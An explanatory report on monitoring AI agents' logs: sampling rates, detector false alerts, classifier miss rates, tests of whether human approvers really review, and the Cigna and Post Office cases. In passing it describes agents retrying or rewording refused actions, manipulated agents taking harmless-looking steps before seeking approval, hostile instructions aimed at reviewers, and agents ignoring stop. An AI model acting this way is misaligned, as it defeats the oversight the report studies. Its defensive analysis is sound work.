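The clinic investigated its referral because a family complained. Many people harmed by an agent will never complain, since they may not know that an agent was involved. An organisation therefore also needs to search the logs of cases that nobody has complained about.

Suppose an organization's agents complete 20,000 runs a month, and ten of those runs (1 in 2,000) do some harm. If a reviewer needs five minutes per run, reading everything takes 1,667 hours a month, which is full-time work for about ten people. Long runs would probably take longer than five minutes each. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) notes that tests of agents can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task.

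The organisation has five main options, which it can combine.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common problems, including ones nobody expected | Most rare harm |
| Rules that trigger review | Known warning signs, such as a retry after a refusal | Harm for which nobody wrote a rule |
| A model that reads every run first | Problems that show only in the meaning of the text | Subtle cases, and harm that depends on facts outside the log |
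| Review of all high-stakes runs | Errors in the categories that could do most damage | Harm in runs that looked routine |
| Aggregate analysis that hides individuals | Patterns across thousands of runs | Single harmful runs and the people they affected |

### What a random sample can show

If a share p of all runs is harmful and reviewers read n of them at random, the chance that they see at least one harmful run is

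1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.0005 and n = 200, the chance of finding at least one such run is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 10%. In about nine months out of ten, the reviewers would spend 17 hours reading and find nothing. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 6,000 runs, which would take about 500 hours.

A sample with no harmful runs sets an upper limit on the harmful rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate p at which a sample of n runs would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 200 runs the limit is 1.5%, or 300 harmful runs in a month of 20,000. A manager who finds no harm in 200 runs can therefore rule out 400 harmful runs a month at the 95% level, but not 200.

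The limit is higher if reviewers miss some of the harm in the logs they read. If they recognise a share s of it, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a violation to rule out a violation rate of 5%. They got about 75 for people who recognise 80% of violations and about 120 for a model that recognises 50%. Both figures match this formula.

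### Choosing runs by what happened in them

Reviewers can do better than picking runs at random if the log shows which ones deserve attention. A rule based on the fields and comparisons in earlier sections could select runs in which the agent retried a refused action, somebody approved a long document within seconds, or an outside service recorded a request that the harness did not.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that such rules must consider a run's whole path, because each step may be permitted even when the sequence is not, as with the breached information barrier. A rule that checks one step at a time must either miss customer data leaving by e-mail or flag every outgoing e-mail. The paper proposes that each rule consider the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, including what other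 agents have done. The paper is conceptual and has no results, so it is unknown how many false alerts such rules would produce.

A trigger can easily select more runs than people have time to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier (here, a model that allows or blocks actions) replaces the human approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a person is brought in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. If a single block triggered a review, the organisation in the example would, at that rate, have to review 2,000 runs a month, which would take 167 hours.

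Another option is to review every run in high-stakes categories, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 runs fall into these categories, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers would need 83 hours to read all 1,000 and would find those eight.

If the organisation has only 17 hours, it can use stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups and samples each at its own rate. Reading 150 high-stakes runs and 50 routine ones gives about a 70% chance of seeing at least one harmful run, compared with 10% for 200 runs drawn from all the runs together. But if all ten harmful runs were in the routine group, the chance would fall below 3%. Finding no harmful runs among the 50 routine ones would also leave an upper limit of 6%, or 1,140 runs, on the number of harmful runs in that group.

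In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend dividing deployments by risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more scrutiny than one that summarises meeting notes. They cite network security as a precedent, where engineers may log only one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate is useful for measuring the general flow of traffic, but it would almost certainly miss a single bad payment.

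### When most alerts are false

A detector, whether a model or simpler software, can examine every run and pass only suspicious ones to people. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful runs, and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it also flags 2% of harmless ones. In a month it produces

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 true alerts
- 0.02 × 19,990 = about 400 false alerts

Reading all 409 alerts takes 34 hours a month, and only one in 45 is real. Most are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to 1. The detector is still far better than chance, since 409 runs picked at random each month would include a harmful one only about once in five months. Halving the false-positive rate would save 17 hours of reading a month, while perfect sensitivity would catch only one more harmful run.

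Staged review reduces false alerts by adding a second, more careful check after the first. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

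The table applies these rates and the earlier ones to the same 20,000 runs. It assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read.

| Method | Runs read | Hours | Harmful runs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 17 | 0.1 |
| Stratified sample | 200 | 17 | 1.2 |
| All high-stakes runs | 1,000 | 83 | 8 |
| Detector with 90% sensitivity and 2% false positives | 409 | 34 | 9 |
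| Anthropic's first stage alone | 1,708 | 142 | 9.3 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 88 | 7 | 8.3 |

On these figures, the second stage saves 135 hours a month but misses one harmful run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, and for a payment system it may not be.

The last two rows make the method look better than it is, because Anthropic measured error rates for single actions and a run contains many. If each of 100 harmless actions independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alert, about a third of harmless runs will produce at least one. An organisation that buys a detector should therefore ask whether its error rates apply to actions or to whole runs.

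Staging also saves computing. If a careful check takes 100 times as much computing as a quick one, and the quick one flags 8.5% of actions, the average action takes 1 + 0.085 × 100 = 9.5 times the computing of a quick check, instead of 100 times. Srikumar and Nguyen report a larger saving for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations in real time. The classifiers originally added 23% to the cost of computing. Running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small flagged share cut this to about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that a bank would find it impractical to keep and process a record of every model call and reasoning step, but they give no storage figures. Storage is fairly cheap if the log saves only what each step added, so reviewers' time is more likely to be the limit.

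### How well models read agents' logs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a baseline from early 2025. It asked models to find each of the 841 errors in a set of traces and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Later that year, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) divided the work among several model judges, each given a narrow question such as whether the agent had kept to its plan. On part of the TRAIL data, the judges together located 241 of 281 errors, or 86%. A single general judge located 31%, or 49% when also given a description of how the agent was built. The 86% isn't directly comparable with the 11%, which required naming each error's type as well as finding it. But the comparison with a single judge suggests that an organisation should give its first reader one question at a time.

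The most useful recent figures come from Mohl and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 search transcripts for four kinds of flaw in tests of agents, such as a correct answer left where the agent could find it. Compared with human grades, sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 3% to 16%. At those false-positive rates, the 20,000 monthly runs in the example would produce 600 to 3,200 false alerts, which would take 50 to 267 hours to read. The 2% rate used above is therefore optimistic.

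The two models often disagreed, so reviewers can find more flaws by using both. For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 found 25% of the flaws and Sonnet found 45%. Flagging a transcript whenever either model did so found 61%, but it raised the false-positive rate to 13%, from 3% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Sonnet.

Newer models have since replaced both readers, and these results concern flawed tests, which are different from harmful actions. The human graders could also see the models' findings when they graded the final set, which may have increased their agreement with the models. Even so, the models found some problems that people would have struggled to find unaided.

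Many of the false alerts occurred because the models lacked context. In one benchmark, software packages were left out on purpose because installing them was part of the task, but a model reported their absence as a fault. In another, the task was to break into a system, and the models flagged almost every transcript for access to forbidden information. An organisation should therefore tell the first reader what each agent is for and what it is allowed to do.

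In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

An automated reviewer can perform worse when it sees more of the log. Anthropic gives its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's prose and the tool results. The reviewer got worse at detecting unauthorised actions when Anthropic put the missing text back. The prose may contain persuasive excuses, a risk METR also encountered when its analysis model adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about. Tool results may contain hostile instructions aimed at the reviewer. But without the tool results, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent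 looked up a job number or invented it. Log review after the run could use two models, one to check the actions and another to check the sources behind them.

### What alert fatigue does to reviewers

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows a long series of mostly false alarms. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) names the rarity of real attacks as a main cause. It also defines a measure of the damage, the uninvestigated rate, as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

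*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in one week from one of several security tools in a company's network. Reviewing those alerts alone would take 1,255 hours at five minutes each.

Uetz and colleagues tested ranking the alerts by a score that combines an alert's severity with what happened around it, including how many alerts, and how many different kinds, the same machine produced at about the same time. Across eight datasets, the score ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. In one dataset with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, while a ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. The method needs no training data, and an ordinary desktop computer can score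 about 413 alerts a second.

The variety of alerts was the best single signal, and rarity on its own did no better than chance. If the same holds for agents, reviewers should read a run with a refused call, an unfamiliar recipient and a four-second approval before one with ten identical refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' logs. Most of the security data came from simulated users, and the best version of the score is available only half an hour after an alert, because it depends on what follows. Uetz and colleagues did not measure whether analysts became less tired.

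Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers measured how attention declines among people who approve an agent's actions. The testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. An automated alternative, which Anthropic sells, blocked 89% of the same commands at any session length. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still let 11% through.

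Tired teams may also add exceptions to a rule to stop it from raising so many alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of security detection rules. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date would force somebody to reconsider it.

### Patterns across many runs

Some harm is invisible in any single run. If a support agent refuses refunds twice as often after a template change, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Reviewers can detect the change by counting outcomes across runs, or by having a model describe each run and grouping similar descriptions.

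Analysing many logs together can also protect privacy, but only if the designer builds the system to do so. This matters because data protection law limits who may read individual logs. *Insights Generator* (2026) evaluates systems that look for patterns across a collection of agent traces. Its standard question calls for the share of traces affected and at least three to five trace identifiers with direct quotations. These details are good evidence for an engineer, but they also identify individual runs and reveal some of their content.

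To hide individuals, the organisation would have to withhold the quotations and identifiers and suppress small groups. Suppressing groups smaller than 20 would also hide the ten harmful runs in the example, even if all ten had the same cause. Aggregate analysis therefore can't replace a method that finds single runs. The organisation could keep the links from each group to its runs, restrict access to them more tightly, and let a reviewer follow them when a pattern suggests that somebody needs a remedy.

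### Checking the first reader

When a model reviews the logs first, people see only what it flags, so they won't find the problems it misses unless they look for them. The simplest check is for a person to read a random sample of the runs the model passed, preferably without seeing its verdicts.

In the example, the detector passes 19,591 runs, one of them harmful. A random sample of 200 has about a 1% chance of including that run, and if the sample contains no harmful runs, the upper limit on missed runs is still about 294. Sampling is much better at finding common faults that the detector misses. If the detector missed a fault present in 2% of runs, a sample of 200 would reveal it with 98% probability.

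To estimate the overall miss rate, reviewers have to weight each run they check by the number of runs it represents. Mohl and colleagues did this after aiming to check 25 flagged and 25 passed transcripts from each benchmark. If reviewers in the example read all 409 flagged runs and 200 of the passed ones, each passed run they read stands for 98. If those 200 happen to include the one harmful run the detector missed, the reviewers would estimate that it had missed 98 and that its sensitivity was 8%, when it is really 90%. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but a single month's figure can be badly wrong.

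Simple agreement is also misleading when harm is rare. A detector that never flags anything would agree with the truth in 99.95% of the runs. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a fixed rule and a model each judged whether an agent's trace supported its answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model accepted 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

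Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a detector's sensitivity well takes about 100 confirmed harmful cases. If 1 in 2,000 runs is harmful, people would have to read 200,000 runs, or ten months of logs, to find that many. The alternative is to plant known harmful cases, for instance by copying real runs and altering one step. If the detector flags 90 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity on cases of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

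The measured miss rate then depends on how hard the planted cases are. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data but 17% of the real unauthorised actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. This account is second-hand and covers 253 actions, some of which never reached the classifier.

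The people who tune the detector should not see all the planted cases. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether an improvement extends beyond the examples they have seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier now stopped about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously stopped.

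The detector that reads the logs first also needs its own log. For every run, including those it does not flag, this log should record the verdict, the score and threshold, the versions of the model and its instructions, which parts of the run it read, and what a person later decided. After an incident, investigators can then tell whether the detector missed the run, nobody opened the alert, or someone opened and dismissed it. These failures need different remedies. For example, OpenAI's responders had an alert about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a more sensitive detector would not have been enough.

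The verdict log also shows when the detector changes. If its alert rate falls from 2% to 0.5% after a model update, the agents may have improved or the detector may have become worse. Running the old and new versions on the same stored runs, including the planted cases, will usually show which happened.

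## Testing whether the oversight is substantive or nominal

A log may show that somebody dismissed an alert or approved an action without showing whether that person thought about it first. An approver who accepts 200 actions in a row may have correctly judged them all to be sound or may have stopped reading after the tenth, and the log entries can look identical. To find out whether its reviewers consider what they are approving or dismissing, an organisation must test them and the arrangements they work under, as well as the agent.

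### What logging can add to oversight

The simplest argument for logs is that people have to find a mistake before they can correct it. In the clinic's case, only the record of the model's input indicated that the mistake came from the summary rather than the model.

Records also help affected people contest a decision, by giving them a stated reason to dispute and an independent reviewer the evidence to judge it. In 2021, the insurer Cigna refused to pay for a blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. According to ProPublica, the refusal letter described the $350 test as not "medically necessary" and bore a Cigna doctor's signature. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who had read his medical record found that the test was justified.

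A log may also make people more careful if they expect somebody to read it, though the evidence for this is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But approvers have little reason to worry about what the log contains if they learn that nobody has opened it in a year.

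The last argument is that records make correction possible. Janssen describes oversight as a loop of sensing, decision and intervention. To keep an agent within a legal limit, somebody has to measure whether it is within the limit, have a rule for what to do when it isn't, and be able to act on that rule. A log provides only the sensing, so it can't correct the agent by itself.

### How logging can fail, or make things worse

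Reviewers have time to check only a fraction of an agent's runs, so they will never read most of a large log. That is wasteful, but the more serious objections concern what happens when people use the records.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. An approval log can make it easier to blame that person because it attaches a name and a time to each approval. The clinic's log records Dr Lind's name beside the letter but no name beside the summary that dropped the result.

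Overseers seem to notice when they have no real part in a decision. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured only how overseers saw their own part, and a manager or a court may see it differently. A log that recorded only the overseers' names and answers could look the same for both groups.

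Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a different objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), arguing that people who can see inside a system may still not understand it or have the power to change it, and that disclosing too much material can hide what matters. Agents can easily produce too much material. Kaptein and colleagues ask whether a reviewer who faces "a wall of context under time pressure" provides meaningful oversight or a rubber stamp. They add that a manipulated agent could take several harmless-looking steps before requesting approval, so that the approver sees only the last one.

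In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

Logs are still useful despite these objections, and Green's remedy depends on them for evidence that oversight works. But the objections do mean that the existence of a log, or of an approval in it, is weak evidence of oversight.

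### Four conditions, and what a log contributes to each

Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

| Condition | What it requires | What a log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences | Supplies much of the information, though not the ability to understand it |
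| Causal power | The ability to influence the system in ways that matter to the overseer's goals | Evidence of whether past refusals and stops took effect |
| Self-control | The ability to act autonomously and stay attentive | Indirect evidence, such as falling refusal rates late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | Almost nothing |

A log can partly supply only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, and only if the information reaches the overseer before the decision. The clinic had the low haemoglobin result on record, but it was in a closed panel on Dr Lind's approval screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, stresses that the overseer also has to know which interventions are possible and what they would do. A transcript usually leaves this out, so an approver may read every word of a proposed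 database change and still not know whether it is reversible.

A log can show whether an approver had the power to stop an agent's actions, but it can't grant that power. If the approver refused 40 e-mails and the mail server has no record of any of them, refusing evidently works. If four of them went out anyway, refusing doesn't always stop an e-mail.

Self-control includes staying attentive, and the log provides only indirect evidence of attention. An approver's 60th decision in an hour probably received less attention than the first, but some people stay careful for longer than others.

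The log provides little evidence of whether an overseer has fitting intentions. Someone who approves everything because the agent is reliable leaves much the same entries as someone who approves everything because their bonus depends on speed. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who won't make the effort is ineffective even if they meet the other three conditions. Evidence about effort is more likely to turn up in targets, pay rules and staffing plans, so an auditor should ask for these along with the log.

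The definition comes from conceptual analysis, so no experiment has shown that these four conditions are enough. Sterz and colleagues also accept that how much knowledge and power an overseer needs depends on the context. Someone who checks meeting notes needs less of both than someone who approves payments.

### How carefully people check a machine's work

Green's pessimism rested largely on studies of older systems that gave people a score or a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number.

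More recent work finds similar weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort matters for approval screens because many require one click to accept an action but a written explanation to refuse it. A log should record how many steps each approval or refusal took, since the design may be suppressing refusals.

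A reliable AI system is in some ways harder to oversee than an unreliable one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging output from an AI system they knew to be usually but not always right. It concludes that helping them in a meaningful way is non-trivial. An organisation should therefore test a new explanation panel or confidence score before counting it as a safeguard.

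Some evidence points the other way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to check the AI's output.

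In an Anthropic study, paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) refused the command. They were professionals, but they worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The figure may therefore understate how well developers protect their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to a product it sells.

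In the same data, these approvers would have added little to the automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Since these users do push back on plans, the low refusal rate for single commands can't be explained just by a general unwillingness to object. Plans arrive less often and concern things the user cares about. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they notice danger.

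Many actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval log doesn't show what people would have decided about those actions. Before studying how people answered approval prompts, an auditor should work out what share of consequential actions anyone could have refused.

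Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

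### Time spent against the material shown

The simplest test compares how long a person took to answer a request with how long the displayed text takes to read. An organisation can run it on almost any log that records when the request appeared, when the person answered, and what the screen displayed. An adult reads roughly 240 words of English a minute, so Dr Lind's 212-word letter would take about 53 seconds to read. She approved it in six. She can't have read it closely in that time, though she may have skimmed it competently.

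Cigna's records allowed the same calculation. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that compared each claim's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. PXDX was a simple matching program, not an AI agent, but its human step resembled an agent's approval screen. When a claim did not match, the system sent it to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents.

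At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the director had spent eight hours on denials on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. The monthly totals alone therefore rule out individual review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. When customers in California sued, the company argued that PXDX was a standard review similar to those of other insurers, as Healthcare Dive reported. That may be true, but it doesn't address how little time the doctors spent on each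 claim. The records show that a doctor could hardly have noticed when the list was wrong, which makes the review nominal. They don't show that any particular denial was wrong, and the list may often have been right.

Appeals can't be relied on to catch the errors if few people appeal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that Cigna's customers appealed were overturned, but a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If both figures applied to the same claims, appeals would reverse 4% of all denials, and nobody would review the 95% that weren't appealed. The 80% rate can't be assumed for those denials, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case.

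Cigna kept these figures for the monthly scorecards that showed its medical directors how quickly they had cleared their cases. The scorecards became evidence about oversight only when journalists obtained them, although anyone inside the company could have done the same calculation. They are also relevant to the company's intentions, since a doctor who receives a monthly count of cases cleared has some reason to go faster.

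Approvers who know they are being timed can leave the screen open while they do something else, and a designer can disable the approve button for 30 seconds, which makes approvers wait but doesn't ensure that they review the case. Workload is harder to fake. Reviewing 300 cases at five minutes each takes 25 hours, so if a log shows one person doing this in one day, either the log is false or the reviews overlapped. An auditor should compare the logged times with the hours people worked, and check whether approvers opened the evidence they would have needed.

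### What an override rate of 1% means

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that people refuse or substantially change. If an agent makes 10,000 proposals in a month and approvers refuse 100, the override rate is 1%. Managers like this measure because it is easy to compute, but it is meaningless without an estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Most that 100 refusals could catch | Fewest that get through |
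|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Suppose approvers refuse 100 of 10,000 proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, that refusal rate may be healthy, because the approvers could have caught all ten errors while refusing 90 sound proposals. If one in ten is wrong, the same rate is alarming, because the approvers let through at least 900 of the 1,000 errors even if every refusal was correct. In general, if a share e of proposals is wrong and approvers refuse a share r, they can catch at most r/e of the errors.

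The override rate is only an upper limit on the share of proposals that an approver correctly rejects. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an override rate of 1% could come from an approver who rejects all the wrong proposals and no others, or from one who rejects proposals at random and catches an average of one error per 100 rejections.

To tell these apart, a second reviewer has to judge a sample of the proposals without seeing the approver's decision. Suppose this reviewer finds that 80 of the 100 refusals were justified and that 6 of 300 randomly chosen approvals were wrong. An error rate of 2% implies about 198 wrong approvals among the 9,900. The agent then made roughly 278 wrong proposals, and the approvers caught 80 of them, or 29%. With only six errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 47%. Even at 47%, the approvers would have missed more than half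 of the wrong proposals.

The override rate barely reflects how well users catch rare dangers. Suppose that one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of all prompts, as they do in Claude Code. If users go from catching 13.6% of the dangerous prompts to catching all of them, the overall refusal rate rises only from 3.00% to 3.09%, a change too small to notice on a chart.

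A rise in the rate isn't necessarily good news either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier habits. On a dashboard, the drift would look like growing human independence. It improved decisions only if the judges were right more often than the tool when the two disagreed.

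The override rate is also easy to game. Approvers with a quota of refusals can meet it by rejecting trivial proposals. An agent may propose a refused action again in different words, so the log shows one refusal and one approval even though the action went ahead. Auditors should therefore check whether each refused action was later carried out, preferably in the log of the system the agent was trying to act on. They should also check which proposals the rate includes, because adding thousands of harmless file reads will lower it without any change in behaviour.

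### Planting errors to see who notices

The second reviewer may also be wrong, and a sample may contain no harmful actions. An organisation can avoid both problems by testing approvers as it would test an automated detector. It plants proposals it knows to be wrong and counts how many the approvers refuse.

Anthropic's study is a useful model because the experimenters changed only the text that the testers saw, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. In a working organisation, the harness would have to block a planted action whatever the approver answers. It should keep the list of planted cases where approvers can't see it, and label the cases in the main log after the test so that investigators don't later mistake a planted payment for a real attempt at fraud.

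Measuring how often approvers catch planted errors takes more cases than people tend to expect. If they catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts than at the start, so an organisation that plants its errors each morning will overestimate the catch rate.

Approvers can learn to recognise planted cases, for instance if they all involve the same invented supplier, or they can warn one another. The organisation may also choose errors that anyone would spot. An outsider can reduce these risks by building the cases from real incidents and near misses and using each only once. Staff should know that such tests happen, though not when. Secret tests of individuals can damage trust, and a team that fears them may refuse anything unusual, which raises its test score but makes the service worse.

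Planted cases can also test whether an approver's decisions affect what the agent does. In a safe copy of the system, an approver refuses an action or presses stop while the agent is halfway through a long task, and the testers check whether the agent stops and how much it does first. If it sends 30 more messages after someone presses stop, a more attentive approver will not fix the problem.

### From finding to change

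Even an attentive reviewer achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. The log should therefore record when each finding was made, when somebody accepted responsibility for it, when any change was made, and when a later check confirmed that the problem had stopped. Organisations often report the median time to close a finding, which leaves out findings that are still open. If eight of ten findings were closed within a week and two have been open for 300 days, the reported median is a week or less, so the report should always include the age of the oldest open finding.

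People may cheat on this measure by reclassifying a finding in order to close it. The British Post Office is a documented example, and its case also shows what can happen when nobody consults a good log.

From 2000, the Post Office's branches used Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. When a branch had less, the Post Office required the subpostmaster who ran it to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. But faults in the software could make Horizon show a shortfall that did not exist. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in every appeal in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's data.

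Fujitsu held audit data with a complete and accurate record of every keystroke at the branch, and the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain it. In disputes, the Post Office relied on management data instead, because retrieving the audit data took time and money. The judge in an earlier civil case found the management data confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. He described the audit data as the best evidence of what had happened, and could think of no sensible reason for not consulting it when a subpostmaster disputed an account.

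The Court of Appeal found nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained the audit data when the Post Office prosecuted Gail Ward, Julian Wilson, Jacqueline McDonald, Scott Darlington and Tracy Felstead, who was 19 when a court sentenced her to six months. In Josephine Hamilton's case, somebody had collected the data on a disc, but nobody examined it for software faults or evidence of theft. Seema Misra's lawyers received a filtered version that did not cover the whole period of the charges, and nobody had examined that either.

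The record is even worse when measured by the time from finding to change. McDonald had made 216 calls to a support line about transaction and balancing problems. In April 2001, Fujitsu noted in its fault records that Royal Mail's own engineers had seen phantom transactions at a branch. Fujitsu attributed them to operator error, a conclusion the civil judge called "simply and entirely unsupportable". The Post Office did not appoint independent reviewers until July 2012, more than 11 years later. In 2013, when another subpostmaster reported a phantom cheque, a senior official replied that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things".

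Post Office Project's *Prosecutions and Appeals* (2021) cites evidence that Fujitsu sometimes recorded faults as user error when the cause was unknown or might have been Horizon. Fujitsu avoided contract penalties if the user was to blame, but the civil judge did not decide whether this had influenced its staff. Whatever the motive, each such entry would have lowered the count of open faults. The same could happen with an agent if its operator is allowed to close complaints as "unclear instructions from the user". Someone with no stake in the result should re-examine a sample of the complaints closed this way.

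The unread log also led to false confidence. In January 2012, when the Post Office's board asked about press criticism of Horizon, it was told, among other things, that the business had won every prosecution that relied on the system's integrity. But the business had won them while withholding the material that defendants needed to challenge the data. An operator makes a similar mistake if it cites a low override rate as proof that its agent is reliable when the approvers have not been checking what they approve.

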